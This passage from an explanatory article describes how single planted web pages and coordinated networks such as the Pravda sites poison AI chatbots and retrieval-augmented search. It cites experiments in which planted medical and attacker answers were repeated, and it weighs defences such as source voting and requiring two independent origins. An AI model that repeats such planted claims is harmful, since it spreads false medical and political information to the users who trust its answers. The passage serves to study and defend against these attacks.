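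Smaller brands were affected most, and questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky shops. In both cases, few other pages would identify the real site. The figures measure how often such shops appear, but not how many of their owners were trying to influence a chatbot.

### Where few reliable pages exist

A journalist showed in February 2026 that one page can be enough to mislead language models when nobody else has written about its subject. He published a page ranking himself among the best hot-dog-eating technology reporters. According to his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, though Claude was not. No truthful page contradicted his, because nobody had a reason to publish one.

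Security researchers have found the same weakness with more serious claims. Lasso Security put an invented medical claim on an ordinary-looking website, with no hidden instructions, and in some cases the claim appeared in AI answers 98% of the time, according to CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026). Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that search agents gave exactly the attacker's answer to about 80% of test questions, and to nearly one in four in a more realistic setting with over 100,000 clean documents.

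Researchers disagree about how far the same explanation applies to political propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts, so its many domains provide almost no independent sources. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. It concluded that the network was deliberately flooding the web to influence AI systems.

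Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to sites in the network. The researchers attributed those references mainly to gaps in reliable coverage rather than to successful manipulation.

The two studies addressed different questions. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce disinformation. Its figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. But a low average does not protect someone who asks about a claim that only the network has covered. The explanations are also compatible, because an attacker who publishes on thousands of subjects will eventually cover some that nobody else has written about, and can create more by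 inventing events.

The two cases call for different remedies. If reliable pages exist but the network outnumbers them, treating its 150 domains as one source would help a great deal. The same rule would still leave one false source if there are no reliable pages to contradict it.

Voting also fails when a planted page supplies the only answer. If every other passage yields "I don't know", RobustRAG's keyword filter keeps the false answer after a single mention. RA-RAG skips sources that have no answer, so it continues down its list until it reaches the attacker's source, even if that source has a low weight. More searching doesn't help, because it only adds a wider variety of irrelevant pages.

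The remaining option is to refuse to answer until at least two independent origins agree. This would have blocked the hot dog story, but it would also block many true answers. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard damaged clean answers, only one source had supported the correct answer. An airline's support number also usually has just one origin. An operator could make exceptions for facts on which a single organisation is the authority, such as its own contact details, and require a second origin for claims about medicine or public events. For a new medical claim, that may mean giving no answer until someone else has investigated it.
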